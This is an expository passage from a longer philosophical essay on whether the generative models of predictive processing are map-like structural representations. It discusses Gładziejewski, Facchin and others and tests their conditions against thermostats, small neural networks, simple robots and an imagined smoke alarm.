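Surprise measures how well the model predicts, but condition (b) requires the model to guide action. Gładziejewski connects the two through a version of predictive processing in which organisms don't reduce prediction error for its own sake. An organism can stay alive only in a limited range of conditions, such as being fed and uninjured, and its model assigns those conditions a high prior probability. Being close to a tiger is therefore a surprising state for a human body. Once a person has inferred from their senses that a tiger is nearby, they can make the prediction of safety come true by running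 away, which is called active inference.

So the success of action depends on the accuracy of perception, which depends on how well the model matches the world in its likelihoods, dynamics and priors. Gładziejewski uses "action" to mean any internally controlled activity that reduces prediction error. This definition doesn't require desires or intentions, so it doesn't bring back an inner reader who consults the model as a person consults a map.

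Gładziejewski suggests treating the prediction of safety like a cross that a walker draws on a map to mark where they want to go. The cross isn't a mistake just because the walker hasn't arrived yet. Likewise, the prediction may still be a representation even though it is false when the person first makes it. His argument is mainly about hypotheses about what is out there now, which are like crosses that mark where the walker is.

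### Working without the target

Like the navigation system's map, a generative model is at least partially detached. The creature acts on its own hypothesis about what is there. Its model constantly predicts what comes next, such as how the tiger's fur would feel, while incoming signals keep correcting the model.

Gładziejewski says matters become "more speculative" when he asks whether generative models can also work in complete detachment from what they represent, as a map of Tokyo can when someone uses it in a European flat. Predictive processing is a theory of perception and action, and it is an open question how far it extends to thinking about absent things. He gives some preliminary reasons for optimism. Brain areas that normally serve perception and movement are also active when people imagine things, and some researchers model thinking as a simulation of causal processes. The high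 levels of a generative model may therefore be able to start a simulation that sends predictions down to the lower levels, even when the thing simulated is absent.

He also mentions two proposals from within predictive processing. The first is that the model encodes how the signals would change if the creature did things it hasn't done, and the creature picks the action that would most reduce its uncertainty. The second, from Hobson and Friston, is that when we dream during REM sleep, the brain runs its model without correction from the senses and removes parameters it doesn't need. He concludes that the question is still open but that the chances are fairly good.

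Facchin, drawing on another of Gładziejewski's papers, gives a stricter definition of detachment. A representation is *weakly decoupled* from its target only if the two are not in causal contact, and *strongly decoupled* only if the whole system is out of causal contact with the target. By this standard, a hypothesis about a tiger in plain view isn't weakly decoupled, because the tiger affects it through the error signal. A prediction of how the fur will feel is weakly decoupled, since a future sensation can't cause a present prediction. Ordinary perception therefore supports detachment over the next few moments, but the likeness to the map of Tokyo rests on the evidence that Gładziejewski himself calls speculative.

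Rats provide firmer evidence. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski report that a rat's place cells also fire in sequence when it is asleep or planning, and that these sequences correspond to routes it could take. They suggest that the rat compares routes in this way to find the shortest. This is good evidence that a brain can use something map-like offline, but it does not settle whether the rat's map is a generative model of the kind that predictive processing posits.

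### Registering an error

On Gładziejewski's account, which he calls a sketch, a hypothesis misrepresents when its place in the model doesn't correspond to the actual cause's place in the world and, as a result, the creature's actions don't keep prediction error low on average. The creature can't compare its model with the world directly, just as the walker can't view the city from above. But it has access to its prediction error, and a large error is indirect evidence that something is wrong. When the error passes a threshold, the creature revises its hypothesis.

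A generative model, like a map, can lead its user wrong in two ways. The model may be inaccurate, like the one with swapped priors or one that doesn't distinguish tigers from toys at all. Or the model may be accurate but misapplied, as when a creature with the right priors sees a tiger through fog and takes it for a toy. This is like having a good map of New York but being wrong about which borough you are in.

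A large prediction error doesn't show whether the model is wrong or has been misapplied, but Gładziejewski points out that predictive processing has a different remedy for each. He suggests that a system in effect treats the model as misapplied when it revises its current hypothesis, and as wrong when it changes the model's parameters through learning.

The tiger example shows that the decision can be mistaken. When the striped shape moves, the second creature's probability for a tiger jumps from 0.03 to 0.66. The creature has corrected its hypothesis as if it had only misapplied a good model, but the fault was in its priors, which only learning over many encounters would correct. Prediction error can also mislead if the system miscalculates the mismatch, a point Gładziejewski credits to a reviewer. The system's action may then fail even though its hypothesis was right.

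Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, build on this account and propose a measure of error that is available to the system itself. Brains probably can't carry out Bayes' rule exactly, so they settle for an approximation. The measure compares the approximate probabilities q with the probabilities p that the system's own model implies, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually written in this setting as

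D = Σ q log₂ (q / p).

If the first creature settles on a probability of 0.5 for a tiger when its model implies 0.69, the divergence is about 0.12 bits. If the second creature calculates its 0.03 exactly, its divergence is zero, even though it is facing a tiger. The divergence measures how far a creature departs from its model, not how accurate the model is. Kiefer and Hohwy discuss a separate measure of objective misrepresentation, which concerns correspondence with the facts.

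### Why he requires all four conditions

A key has to match the inside of its lock to work, so it seems to have an exploited resemblance to the lock, but nobody thinks it represents the lock. Gładziejewski, who cites Tonneau for the example, concludes that exploited resemblance isn't enough for representation. Guiding action while detached isn't enough either, since critics of representation have described structures that do this without representing anything in an explanatorily useful sense. He therefore rests his case on the combination of all four properties, which he considers immune to such counterexamples "at least provisionally".

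The conditions support one another. Detachment excludes a key, for example, because a key is no use away from its lock. Resemblance runs in both directions, and Facchin explains that action guidance also deals with this, because people use the map to get around the town and not the reverse. Facchin also thinks that error detection helps to exclude trivial cases, though some philosophers would drop that condition. However, Facchin argues that some receptors satisfy all four conditions, so together they may not exclude every trivial case.

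In *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, Daniel Williams (2017) agrees with Gładziejewski that predictive processing meets Ramsey's job-description challenge. In Williams's view, it does so partly because it posits structural representations, which is the same reason Ramsey gave for classical theories.

### Why he denies that generative models are receptors

Reducing prediction error makes a creature's hypotheses correlate more closely with the causes of its signals. Receptors also correlate with conditions in the world, but Gładziejewski argues that the hypotheses are not just receptors, because their correlation arises differently. The world causes a receptor's state, while the creature generates its hypotheses internally and the world only corrects them.

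The two creatures received the same signal but arrived at 0.69 and 0.03, entirely because of what their models already contained. But correction is still a causal influence, and sometimes a very strong one. In a toy model with a single cause and no prior, the estimate follows the signal about as closely as a thermostat's strip follows the temperature. Gładziejewski's contrast is therefore convincing only for models whose priors and dynamics contribute substantially to the estimate.

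Gładziejewski and Miłkowski later developed the contrast with two travellers crossing a city. One knows the route by habit and turns left at the church, then right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and uses satellite navigation. We can explain the first traveller's success by listing the cues and responses, but to explain the other's we also have to mention what is in the navigation system, because that traveller acts on its instructions. They add that internal control isn't enough for representation, and that the system must also exploit a resemblance.

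In the joint paper, they also concede that the sensory system is "a detector of sorts" that supplies the feedback, and that the model would go badly astray without it. Gładziejewski had earlier written that receptors have no part in the account. A predictive system therefore contains both receptors and map-like representations, and the remaining claim is that the generative model isn't one of the receptors.

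### What the case leaves open about the brain

Gładziejewski calls his treatment of structural resemblance "very sketchy". One side of the mapping is fairly clearly the pattern of causes and probabilities in the world. The other side has to be something in the nervous system, and he asks how nervous tissue encodes likelihoods, dynamics and priors. He calls this a vast and partly open subject, cites research on how brain areas exchange messages and how neurons encode probabilities, and sets the details aside. Facchin objects that a Bayesian network is a mathematical object and so can't be the physical vehicle required for the argument.

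The tiger example has the same gap. The arithmetic gives 0.69 whether the prior of 0.9 is in the strength of some connections, in the resting activity of some cells, or spread so widely that no part of the brain corresponds to it. Shea's first requirement is that processing should be sensitive to the relations among the vehicle's parts, and we can't check this without knowing what the parts are. In the rat, an experimenter would at least know where to intervene, because neuroscientists can record place cells and their joint activity, whereas someone would have to find the tiger prior before running the same test on it.

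## Finding the physical structure that is supposed to resemble the world

A town map can guide a walker because it is a physical object with marks the walker can see. Facchin objects that the Bayesian network in Gładziejewski's argument is only a set of nodes joined by a set of edges, and that a set can't cause anything.

If only the model's graph resembles the world, the model fails two of the four conditions that Gładziejewski took from maps. One requires the vehicle to resemble its target, but a vehicle is concrete and a graph is abstract. Even if we let the graph count as the vehicle, it couldn't guide action, as another condition requires, because processing in a brain responds only to physical properties. Gładziejewski holds that representations are real parts of the brain's machinery, so he needs some part of that machinery to resemble the world. The problem might not matter to someone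 who regarded representations as useful fictions.

Facchin finds that writers on predictive processing apply the word "model" to the whole brain, the connections between neurons, networks of brain areas, single levels of the cortical hierarchy and even the spinal cord. These candidates can't all be the vehicle of the same representation.

### What the vehicle would have to match

The physical structure is easier to look for if we know which features of the world it should resemble. Gładziejewski listed likelihoods, dynamics and priors. In *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, Wiese accepts that generative models are structural representations but doubts that brains have to represent probabilities.

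Suppose an animal estimates a quantity that it expects to be about μ, with variance τ², and then takes n measurements that average e, each with variance σ². If the distributions are bell-shaped, Bayesian inference gives the new estimate

(τ²e + (σ²/n)μ) / (τ² + σ²/n).

With invented values of μ = 10, τ² = 4, n = 4, e = 16 and σ² = 16, the new estimate is (64 + 40)/8 = 13. This is Bayesian inference, but none of the numbers in the calculation is a probability. A neuroscientist who searched this animal's brain for a state representing "probability 0.9" might find nothing, even though the animal was doing exactly what the theory describes.

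Wiese concludes that the resemblance should lie in functional relations, or how one variable depends on another. Predictive processing needs these, because a system can't predict a signal without some estimate of how causes produce signals. If the brain's variables depend on one another as the corresponding variables in the world do, we can map one set onto the other.

Wiese also asks what such variables would be about, using a distinction from the philosopher Frances Egan. A cash register that adds 1 and 1 has states with the *mathematical* contents 1, 1 and 2. Those states may also have *cognitive* contents, such as the price of an apple, the price of a pear and the total due. The mathematical contents limit which cognitive contents we can sensibly assign, since the output of a machine that adds two prices can't stand for "twice the price of the first item". But they don't determine the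 cognitive contents, because the same states could represent the prices of other goods.

Finding the right functional relations in a brain would not specifically support predictive processing either. Rick Grush's earlier theory posits *emulators*, inner models that predict, for instance, the feedback from a moving arm. Wiese points out that emulators have the same general structure as the models in predictive processing and also use prediction errors.

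### Cortical wiring matched to a graph

Perhaps we can use the graph to find the vehicle. If some part of the cortex resembles the graph and the graph resembles the world, that part of the cortex should also resemble the world. Neuroscientists have published graphs of predictive processing and matched them to layers and connections in the cortex.

Facchin replies that these graphs don't depict anything outside the brain. They show how predictions and errors could travel between groups of neurons, so a cortex that matches them resembles a diagram of its own message passing. Using them in the argument also assumes that the messages are about something, which the argument was meant to establish.

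This argument has another problem. The definition of resemblance that Gładziejewski uses requires only some parts to match, so the graph could resemble both the cortex and the world without the cortex resembling the world. The parts of the graph that match the cortex might not be the parts that match the world.

Facchin allows that a graph of a specific target in the world, matched to a specific circuit, would be enough, but in 2021 he knew of none in the literature. A later chapter by Gładziejewski, *Predictive processing, implicit and explicit*, describes a circuit of roughly this kind, adapted from work by Rafal Bogacz and Karl Friston. A simple organism has to estimate the size of a piece of food from a single light signal. The activity of one neuron, or group of neurons, holds the current estimate φ, and other neurons hold the prediction errors. The strength of one connection stores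 the size the organism expects beforehand, and the strengths of others store the variances.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal is normally twice the size of the food. The signal is 10 with variance 4, and the expected size is 3 with variance 1. The estimate settles where the pull of the signal balances the pull of the expectation:

2(10 − 2φ)/4 = (φ − 3)/1,

which gives φ = 4. If an experimenter strengthened the connection that stores the expected size until it stood for 5, the estimate would settle at 5.

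This circuit is a reasonable answer to the demand for a vehicle. The estimate corresponds to the food, the predicted signal corresponds to the real signal, and a physical pathway makes the predicted signal depend on the estimate as the real signal depends on the food. We also know where to intervene. But with a single cause there is very little structure to match, and Gładziejewski says the resemblance becomes clearer in models with many related variables. The circuit is also a proposal about how brains might work, and a real brain may not keep each quantity in its own place.

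Gładziejewski accepts that some predictive mechanisms contain no such model. Cells in the retina, for example, respond when the light at one point differs from the light around it. We could say the retina "predicts" uniform patches, which are common in natural scenes, but no part of it stands for the causes of the light. Its wiring just makes it respond efficiently to the images it usually receives.

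### Connection weights

We can use artificial neural networks to see what happens when a system learns a generative model instead of having one designed for it. Researchers often say that the network stores this model in its connection weights, and several writers on predictive processing say the same about connections in the brain. Facchin thinks this counts against structural resemblance, because each weight usually helps store many things at once.

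A very small network shows the problem. It has two inputs, two outputs and four connections, with the weights

W = ½ [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

Each row contains the weights for one output. Given the input (1, 1), the first output is ½ + ½ = 1 and the second is ½ − ½ = 0. Given (1, −1), the outputs are 0 and 1. The network therefore stores two associations:

- (1, 1) leads to (1, 0)
- (1, −1) leads to (0, 1)

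Suppose tigers produce the first input and toy tigers the second. No single weight is responsible for tigers alone. If we change the top right weight from ½ to 0, the tiger input gives (½, 0) and the toy input gives (½, 1), so both outputs are wrong. Changing any of the other three weights also changes both outputs. Philosophers call representations that share the same physical resources in this way *superposed*.

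The definition of resemblance requires a one-to-one mapping between the parts that match. Some philosophers use looser definitions, and Facchin accepts that several parts of a vehicle could correspond to one part of the target. But he argues that one part of the vehicle can't correspond to several parts of the target. Suppose one dot on a map stands for both the station and the school, and the dot for the church is above it. The map then has the same problem as the state that means "dog or sheep", because it is accurate if the church is north of either building and wrong only if the church is north of neither.

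The argument works for single weights but doesn't automatically extend to groups of weights. In the small network, the top row as a whole responds to the tiger input and gives zero for the toy input, while the bottom row does the reverse. So the rows map one-to-one onto the two associations, even though the individual weights don't.

This escape isn't always available. Suppose the network has to turn (1, 1) into (3, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, 3). The weights that do this are

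[[2, 1], [2, −1]],

and now both rows respond to both inputs. We can still write the matrix as the sum of a tiger part and a toy part:

[[1.5, 1.5], [0.5, 0.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [1.5, −1.5]].

But both parts are spread over the same four connections, so neither has a connection of its own. Whether weights can be the parts of a map therefore depends on how they are organised in a particular network. The food circuit would not have this problem, because it has a separate connection for the expected size.

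### Activity patterns

The small network's two outputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), do correspond one-to-one to tigers and toys. Perhaps we should look for the resemblance among patterns of activity and leave out the weights. The definition seems to allow this because it requires only some parts of the vehicle to match. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed something like this: the layout of a trained network's activation space resembles the domain the network has learned about.

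Facchin accepts that this resemblance exists but denies that it belongs to a vehicle. An activation space is abstract, and the units are in only one of its possible states at a time. When the small network's output is (1, 0), the pattern (0, 1) doesn't exist in the network, and neither does the distance between the two. On a town map, by contrast, the marks for the station and the church are both on the paper at the same time. A single activity pattern might get its content from its position in the space, but that wouldn't make the pattern resemble a tiger.

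Facchin also doubts that we can leave the weights out of the structure that is supposed to resemble the world. A structural representation becomes more accurate when its parts are rearranged to resemble the target more closely, and learning makes a network more accurate by changing its weights, so the weights should be among the parts that resemble the target. This doesn't follow, because changing the weights also changes the activity patterns that the network produces. Learning could therefore improve the representation without the weights being part of it, just as a printer can correct the map a walker uses by altering the printing plate.

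The point about activation spaces is harder to answer. One option is to define a structural representation as a *collection* of vehicles whose relations mirror relations in the world, as Nicholas Shea does. In a later paper, *Neural Representations Unobserved* (2023), Facchin replies that a collection of states that occur at different times is a set, which is abstract and so can't be a component of a mechanism.

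However, the same paper acknowledges that Ramsey used the term "structural representation" for single vehicles that belong to such a collection. The requirement that all the parts be present together comes from Gładziejewski's comparison with a map, and a posit might pass Ramsey's test without meeting it. The requirement also seems too strict because, as the paper notes, it would exclude inner simulations, whose successive states match those of some process. Kelvin's tide predictor works this way, and it is clearly a model.

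A system can be sensitive to the relation between two states without being in both at once. If an animal runs further the closer its current activation pattern is to the typical tiger pattern, it is using distances in its activation space, even though only one of the patterns occurs at a time. The problem with defining representations this way is that the different curves of a thermostat's strip at different temperatures also form a collection whose order mirrors the order of the temperatures.

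### The whole brain

Friston has suggested a much larger vehicle, the whole brain, which might be the model if its anatomy reflects the causal structure of its surroundings. For example, what an object is and where it is can vary independently, and the visual system processes the two in largely separate pathways.

Facchin agrees that there is a resemblance here but thinks it isn't enough to establish representation. Neuroscientists use "representation" for states of the brain, such as its response to a face, not for the whole brain. A representation of the whole world would also do little to explain how someone recognises a tiger. And a living brain is always in causal contact with the world, so the model could never work while detached from what it represents.

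Kiefer and Hohwy's account in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* avoids some of these problems by starting from neural activity rather than anatomy. On their view, the brain contains a network of hypotheses, which Facchin interprets as patterns of neural activity that cause one another. The pattern for "It's raining" tends to cause the pattern for "The street is wet", much as rain makes streets wet. Each pattern gets its content from its role in the network, so the account can explain how particular states represent particular things.

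Facchin raises three objections to treating this network as a structural representation. The first is again about detachment. Single patterns can occur without their targets, as when someone dreams of rain, but the vehicle is the whole network and its target is the world. A smaller vehicle would help, such as the part of the network that deals with weather, which could be active on a dry day. But Kiefer and Hohwy can't easily choose one, because they hold that we can't settle the content of one part of the network without settling that of the others.

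The second objection is that treating the causal links between patterns as part of the vehicle seems to make them part of the representation rather than steps that the brain performs on it. Predictive processing is supposed to explain perception as inference, and those links were the obvious candidates for the inferences.

Facchin's third objection is that resemblance becomes redundant. If a pattern's role in the brain fixes its content, the pattern would have that content whether or not the network resembled anything outside. Kiefer and Hohwy had already answered that these roles are inductive inferences, which track regularities in the world, and that the resemblance still explains why behaviour succeeds. Facchin thinks this makes resemblance a side effect of whatever determines content.

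Ramsey's challenge is to show how a pattern functions as a representation. Something other than resemblance could determine what each pattern is about, so this criticism is less damaging here than the first two objections. It would be serious if resemblance had to explain content.

### What recordings of brains show

All these candidates come from theory, but neuroscientists have also recorded brain activity at many scales. Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that none of these recordings has revealed a vehicle that meets Gładziejewski's conditions.

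Single neurons are the easiest candidates to rule out, because a single neuron's response has no obvious parts that could match parts of the target. A cell in the visual cortex may respond most strongly to a bar at a certain angle, for example, but nobody claims that the first spike in its response represents the left end of the bar.

Maps in the cortex look more promising. Neighbouring parts of the body mostly send touch signals to neighbouring areas of the cortex, so textbooks draw a distorted little person stretched across the surface of the brain. Facchin doubts that the brain uses this layout, because moving the neurons around while keeping all their connections and responses the same should leave behaviour unchanged.

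He supports this with an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, who gave rats infrared sensors connected to the touch area of the brain. In some rats the connections followed the body map, and in others they didn't. Rats in the first group learned to use the sensors faster, but the others eventually did just as well. The result is only suggestive because, as Facchin notes, the experimenters changed which sensor fed which neurons as well as the layout. The difference in learning speed might also mean that the layout helps during learning.

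In the rat's place cells, the relevant structure is which cells tend to activate which others, not their physical layout, and this structure affects behaviour. Facchin argues that it fails the one-to-one requirement because place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so a cell doesn't stand for just one place. He adds that cells with several targets are common throughout cortical maps, and that one study found more sites controlling several limbs as animals developed and their movements improved. If more overlap goes with better performance, success doesn't seem to depend on a one-to-one match.

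A defender could say that context determines what a cell represents, so that it represents a place while the rat is running through a maze. Facchin answers that this won't help when the rat is planning or asleep, since its surroundings then don't determine a single target. But groups of place cells might correspond to single places even if individual cells don't, just as each row of weights in the small network served one association while single weights served both. Facchin allows that better techniques might reveal important groupings of neurons larger than single cells but smaller than whole maps.

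Brain scans can also show which things produce similar patterns of activity. Researchers compare every pair of patterns and put the differences in a table, which often matches people's judgements of how similar the things are. Facchin replies that the table is a product of the analysis, not something in the brain. The patterns may also be similar because of what the brain is doing rather than what it represents. For example, a smiling face and a puppy may produce similar activity because the person likes both.

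Gualtiero Piccinini reads the evidence very differently. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, he says that representations were first posited, unobserved, in the nineteenth century, but that neuroscientists can now observe, measure and manipulate them in the laboratory. He also counts several cortical maps as structural representations.

This disagreement is partly about what an observation would have to show. An experimenter can record a neural state, find out what it responds to and change behaviour by altering it. But someone could do the same with the firing pin of a gun, which doesn't represent anything. To show that a state is a *structural representation*, the experimenter would also have to identify its parts, match them to parts of the world and show that success depends on the match. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski proposed a test of this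 kind for place cells.

### Unjustified, not false

The later paper says that the candidates it examines fail in principle, though it leaves room for vehicles not yet identified. The 2021 paper's conclusion is more modest. Facchin calls the claim that generative models are structural representations "presently unjustified" and says explicitly that he isn't calling it false. Someone could still justify it by finding a suitable vehicle, and the food circuit shows roughly what one might look like.

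Even if a generative model is useful only when it matches the world, the system running it need not contain a physical structure that resembles the world. An ordinary computer can run a generative model by manipulating arbitrary symbols. The program may predict the weather very well although nothing in the arrangement of the computer's voltages resembles a storm.

Facchin explains this by distinguishing *being* a model from *encoding* one. His hard drive encodes early drafts of his paper, but the drive is not a draft. If predictive processing claims only that the brain encodes a generative model, the theory could be true even if no part of the brain resembled the world. The brain might still represent, but it would need to pass Ramsey's test in some way other than by working like a map.

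## Whether the four conditions tell a map from a thermostat

By Gładziejewski's conditions, a physical structure in the brain represents part of the world if it resembles that part and the animal exploits the resemblance to guide its actions, can use the structure while it is detached from its target, and can detect errors in it. These conditions are useful only if they exclude things that clearly don't represent. They are supposed to exclude receptors, such as the metal strip in a thermostat, but several philosophers have argued that some receptors meet them.

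### A shadow and a fruit fly

Morgan starts from an example that Ramsey used to argue against counting receptors as representations. Someone plants a tree to shade a certain spot at a certain time of day. They rely on the way the shadow depends on the sun's position, but they use the shadow to keep cool, not to find out where the sun is. Ramsey concludes that people can use a thing for its reliable responses without using it as a representation.

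Morgan replies that the shadow also resembles the sun's position structurally. A 10-metre tree casts a shadow of about 17 metres when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, 10 metres at 45 degrees and 6 metres at 60 degrees, so a shorter shadow always goes with a higher sun. If the example shows that reliable response isn't enough for representation, it also shows that resemblance isn't enough. A defender of inner maps could answer that the person in the shade isn't using the shadow to deal with the sun. But Dretske's account of receptors also requires this kind of use. Fruit flies, for example, have neurons whose activity varies with the temperature, and the flies use them to avoid heat.

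To make the comparison exact, Morgan borrows a definition from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel. One system represents another if its structure matches the other's, if causal influence from the other system maintains the match, and if the match helps to control behaviour towards that system. The fly's neurons meet this definition. However, the causal requirement makes Morgan's conclusion easier to reach, because receptors' job is to respond to a target. It also seems to exclude one of Ramsey's examples of a structural representation, a toy car steered by a groove in the shape of the road, because the groove wouldn't change if the road did.

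Gładziejewski's definition has no such causal requirement, but it adds detachment and error detection, so a critic has to show that receptors can meet those conditions too. Facchin tries to show this, building on Morgan and on Nirshberg and Shapiro, who hold that receptors and structural representations differ only in degree and that either both count as representations or neither does.

### Three temperatures and three lengths

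The first condition is easy for a receptor to meet. Take a strip with three possible lengths, each of which sets the furnace differently (the figures are invented):

| Temperature | Normal length | Scrambled length | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 100.0 mm | 100.2 mm | full |
| 20° | 100.1 mm | 100.0 mm | low |
| 25° | 100.2 mm | 100.1 mm | off |

Each normal length corresponds to a temperature, and the relation "longer than" corresponds to "hotter than". Whenever one length is longer than another, its corresponding temperature is hotter. Facchin points out that this satisfies the definition of structural resemblance that Gładziejewski uses, and that other receptors satisfy it in similar ways. For instance, the float in a fuel gauge sinks as the tank empties.

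Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that the strip resembles the temperature but deny that the thermostat exploits the resemblance. They imagine an intervention that scrambles the strip's shapes, as in the third column. The strip is now shorter at 20° than at 15°, so the order of its lengths no longer matches the order of the temperatures. But the room stays just as comfortable as long as each length still occurs at its own temperature and still produces the right furnace setting, so the thermostat's success doesn't depend on the resemblance. A map's user, by contrast, would get lost if someone moved its stations around.

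This reply depends on what we do to the rest of the thermostat. A simple thermostat has a single contact, so the furnace runs whenever the strip is shorter than, say, 100.05 mm. If we scramble the lengths and leave the contact alone, the furnace runs at 20° and stays off at 15°. The scrambled strip works only if we also rewire the thermostat so that each length has its own connection to the furnace.

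An ordinary thermostat therefore depends on the order of its lengths, but only for one comparison, while a walker planning a route may compare dozens of distances. This supports Nirshberg and Shapiro's view that the difference between a map and a thermostat is one of degree, at least when it comes to exploiting a resemblance.

### Whether order in time is more than accuracy

Facchin answers the scrambling argument differently, by pointing to a resemblance that the thermostat depends on however it is wired. Suppose the room warms from 15° to 20° in an hour, and to 25° an hour later. The strip has to go through the corresponding states in the same order and at the same intervals as the room temperature. If it reached the state for 25° after one hour and the state for 20° after two, the furnace would be off at 20°, when it should be on low, and on low at 25°, when it should be off.

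He concludes that the thermostat exploits a resemblance between two sequences, and argues that every receptor must have such a resemblance. If the timing of a receptor's states were unrelated to the timing of the target's states, finding the receptor in state V would not change the probability of any target state T, so P(T | V) would equal P(T) and the receptor would indicate nothing.

But this may show only that a receptor has to be accurate. Suppose a strip enters every state exactly an hour late. Its states follow one another in the same order and at the same intervals as the temperatures, so the resemblance in time is perfect. The thermostat still fails, because when the room reaches 20° the strip has only just entered the state for 15° and the furnace runs at full power. The thermostat works only if the strip is in the right state at the right moment, and a strip that is always in the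 right state will automatically go through its states in the right order.

Facchin considers the objection that indication, not resemblance, explains a receptor's success, and replies that indication is itself a case of structural resemblance. But the sluggish strip shows that even if all indication involves this resemblance, the resemblance can exist without the accuracy that makes the thermostat work. The thermostat also doesn't compare the strip's present state with an earlier one, so it isn't sensitive to the relation that is supposed to matter.

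The same problem affects his treatment of Shea's hypothetical example, in which vervet monkeys have higher-pitched alarm calls for taller predators. He accepts that the monkeys may ignore the pitches but argues that they exploit the order of the calls, since calls in the wrong order would get monkeys killed. But those monkeys would die only because some monkeys would hear the wrong call for the predator in front of them.

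### Robots that act without contact

A receptor also seems unable to work while detached from its target. A thermometer sealed off from the air, for example, no longer indicates the air's temperature. Facchin looks for counterexamples among robots with very simple control systems.

DidaBots are robots that push cubes into heaps. They have sensors on their sides but none at the front, so a robot runs into a cube straight ahead without detecting it and pushes it along. When a side sensor registers another cube, the robot turns away from it and leaves the first cube near the second. Facchin counts the pushing as action guided by detached receptors, because it continues only while no sensor is in contact with a cube. He grants that the detachment is weak, since the robot itself is touching the cube it pushes.

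The sensors may meet the detachment condition in this weak sense, but they don't do what a detached map does. A map of Tokyo still shows the city's layout when someone reads it in Europe. The sensors are in the same state whether the robot is pushing a cube or crossing an empty floor, so nothing in them stands in for the cube at the front.

A robot controlled by a network that Harvey and colleagues evolved meets the condition more fully. Its task was to keep a moving target in view, and when it had no contact with the target, it turned on the spot to look for it. A touch receptor in the network started the turning by feeding its own noisy output back into itself until it produced enough activity to move the robot. The receptor therefore guided the search while the whole robot had no causal contact with the target. The control also came from inside the robot, which Gładziejewski and Miłkowski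 regard as characteristic of structural representations, not receptors.

But the activity that built up was noise, which, as Facchin describes it, didn't depend on where the target was or how it was moving. So during the search, the receptor didn't resemble the target in any way the robot could exploit. The receptor met the detachment condition only when it didn't meet the resemblance condition.

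Facchin's example of error detection is a robot built by Bovet, which has a small network for each sense and for its motors. In each network, one group of units registers the current input. A second group receives signals from the other networks and takes on the state that the input should have, given what the rest of the robot is doing. When the robot drives forward, for example, the second group in the visual network takes on the state that goes with an expanding view. A third group responds to the difference between the first two, which is a simple prediction error. The motors run only while at least one network sends out an error. In experiments by Bovet and Pfeifer, the robot learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze using a touch cue.

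Facchin says that the receptors in this robot jointly meet all four conditions. They resemble their targets as all receptors do, they drive the motors and they register errors, and at the start of each trial the robot has no causal contact with the reward. But the conditions are supposed to apply to one vehicle and one target. Here the receptors resemble whatever stimulates them, while the robot is detached from the reward. Facchin doesn't identify a state that resembles the reward's position in the maze.

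The units that hold the expected input are a better candidate. However, Facchin notes that the network behaves as if it contained a forward model, which predicts the sensory effects of movement. A defender of Gładziejewski could therefore say that if the robot meets the conditions, it does so because it contains a very small generative model.

### An alarm for fumes it can't detect

Facchin's last example is an imaginary smoke alarm in which a single component is detached from the thing it matches. Suppose fires in a certain building give off heavy fumes that stay near the floor after the fire is out. The alarm's sensor is on the ceiling, so the fumes never reach it. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores electrical energy, between the alarm's switch and its bell. The capacitor charges while the fire burns and then keeps the bell ringing until the charge runs out. A longer fire produces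 more fumes and more charge, so the charge matches the amount of fumes even though neither affects the other.

Suppose each minute of fire adds one unit of charge and one unit of fumes. Once the fire is out, the capacitor loses half a unit a minute and the ventilation removes half a unit a minute. After a ten-minute fire, the bell rings for another 20 minutes and stops just as the fumes clear. If someone installs fans that remove a whole unit a minute, the fumes clear in ten minutes but the bell still rings for 20, which is ten minutes too long.

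Facchin adds error detection with a timer, which silences the bell unless a heat-sensitive strip stops the countdown. If something other than a fire set off the smoke sensor, the room doesn't heat up and the bell soon stops. The timer catches false reports of fire but not the mismatch with the new fans. That is probably enough error detection, since map users don't detect every error either.

The capacitor therefore plausibly meets all four conditions. But Facchin says it is only a battery that keeps a bell ringing, and that we can understand the whole device without mentioning representation. If he is right, meeting all four conditions is not sufficient for something to be a representation.

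This example is harder to answer than the thermostat. The air keeps putting the thermostat's strip into the right state, but once the fire is out, nothing outside adjusts the capacitor's charge to match the fumes. The alarm stops at the right time only if the charge runs down as the fumes clear, so the resemblance over time explains the alarm's accuracy.

The same fact makes it less obvious that the capacitor doesn't represent. Calling it a battery explains why the bell keeps ringing, but not why it stops at the right time. In this respect the capacitor is like Kelvin's tide predictor, which keeps time with the tides and is clearly a model.

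Perhaps, then, the capacitor is just a very simple structural representation. Facchin objects that it would fail the error condition without the timer, and that adding the timer doesn't change how the capacitor works. But something can start to represent without itself changing, as driftwood does when someone starts using it as a map. His objection is stronger against the error condition, because it is hard to see why a timer elsewhere in the circuit should make the capacitor a representation rather than just a battery.

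A defender might still argue that the capacitor represents because its match with the fumes explains the alarm's success. Facchin replies that the same is true of a gun's firing pin, since a gun becomes less reliable as the positions of its pin and trigger match less closely. However, the pin cannot stay matched to the trigger while detached from it.

### Tightening the conditions

We could exclude receptors by requiring a closer resemblance, such as isomorphism, but Facchin replies that his examples already meet that standard. We could also refuse to count resemblances in time. He finds this ad hoc and says it would exclude artificial neural networks, which are supposed to resemble their targets in how they respond to inputs.

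A better requirement would be that the system exploits the resemblance to a target *while* it is detached from that target. This is roughly how Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe offline use, where the system transforms the vehicle internally and relies on the result, and its success depends on how closely the transformation resembles what would happen in the target. The DidaBots' sensors and the evolved robot's receptor fail this requirement. A rat that plans routes with its place cells meets it, but the capacitor also meets it once the fire is out.

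Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, argues that tightening the notion creates a different problem. Artiga distinguishes five readings of "structural representation", each stricter than the one before, and describes a mechanism that meets each of them:

| What the reading requires | Example |
|---|---|
| The system uses states, and their structural match with the world explains its success | A cricket's ultrasound cell |
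| It also uses relations between the states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
| Some part of it responds to those relations | Neurons that fire together to show that features belong to one object |
| It performs varied mathematical operations on the states | An insect's comparison of a remembered view with the present one |
| It can work offline | A rat's place cells |

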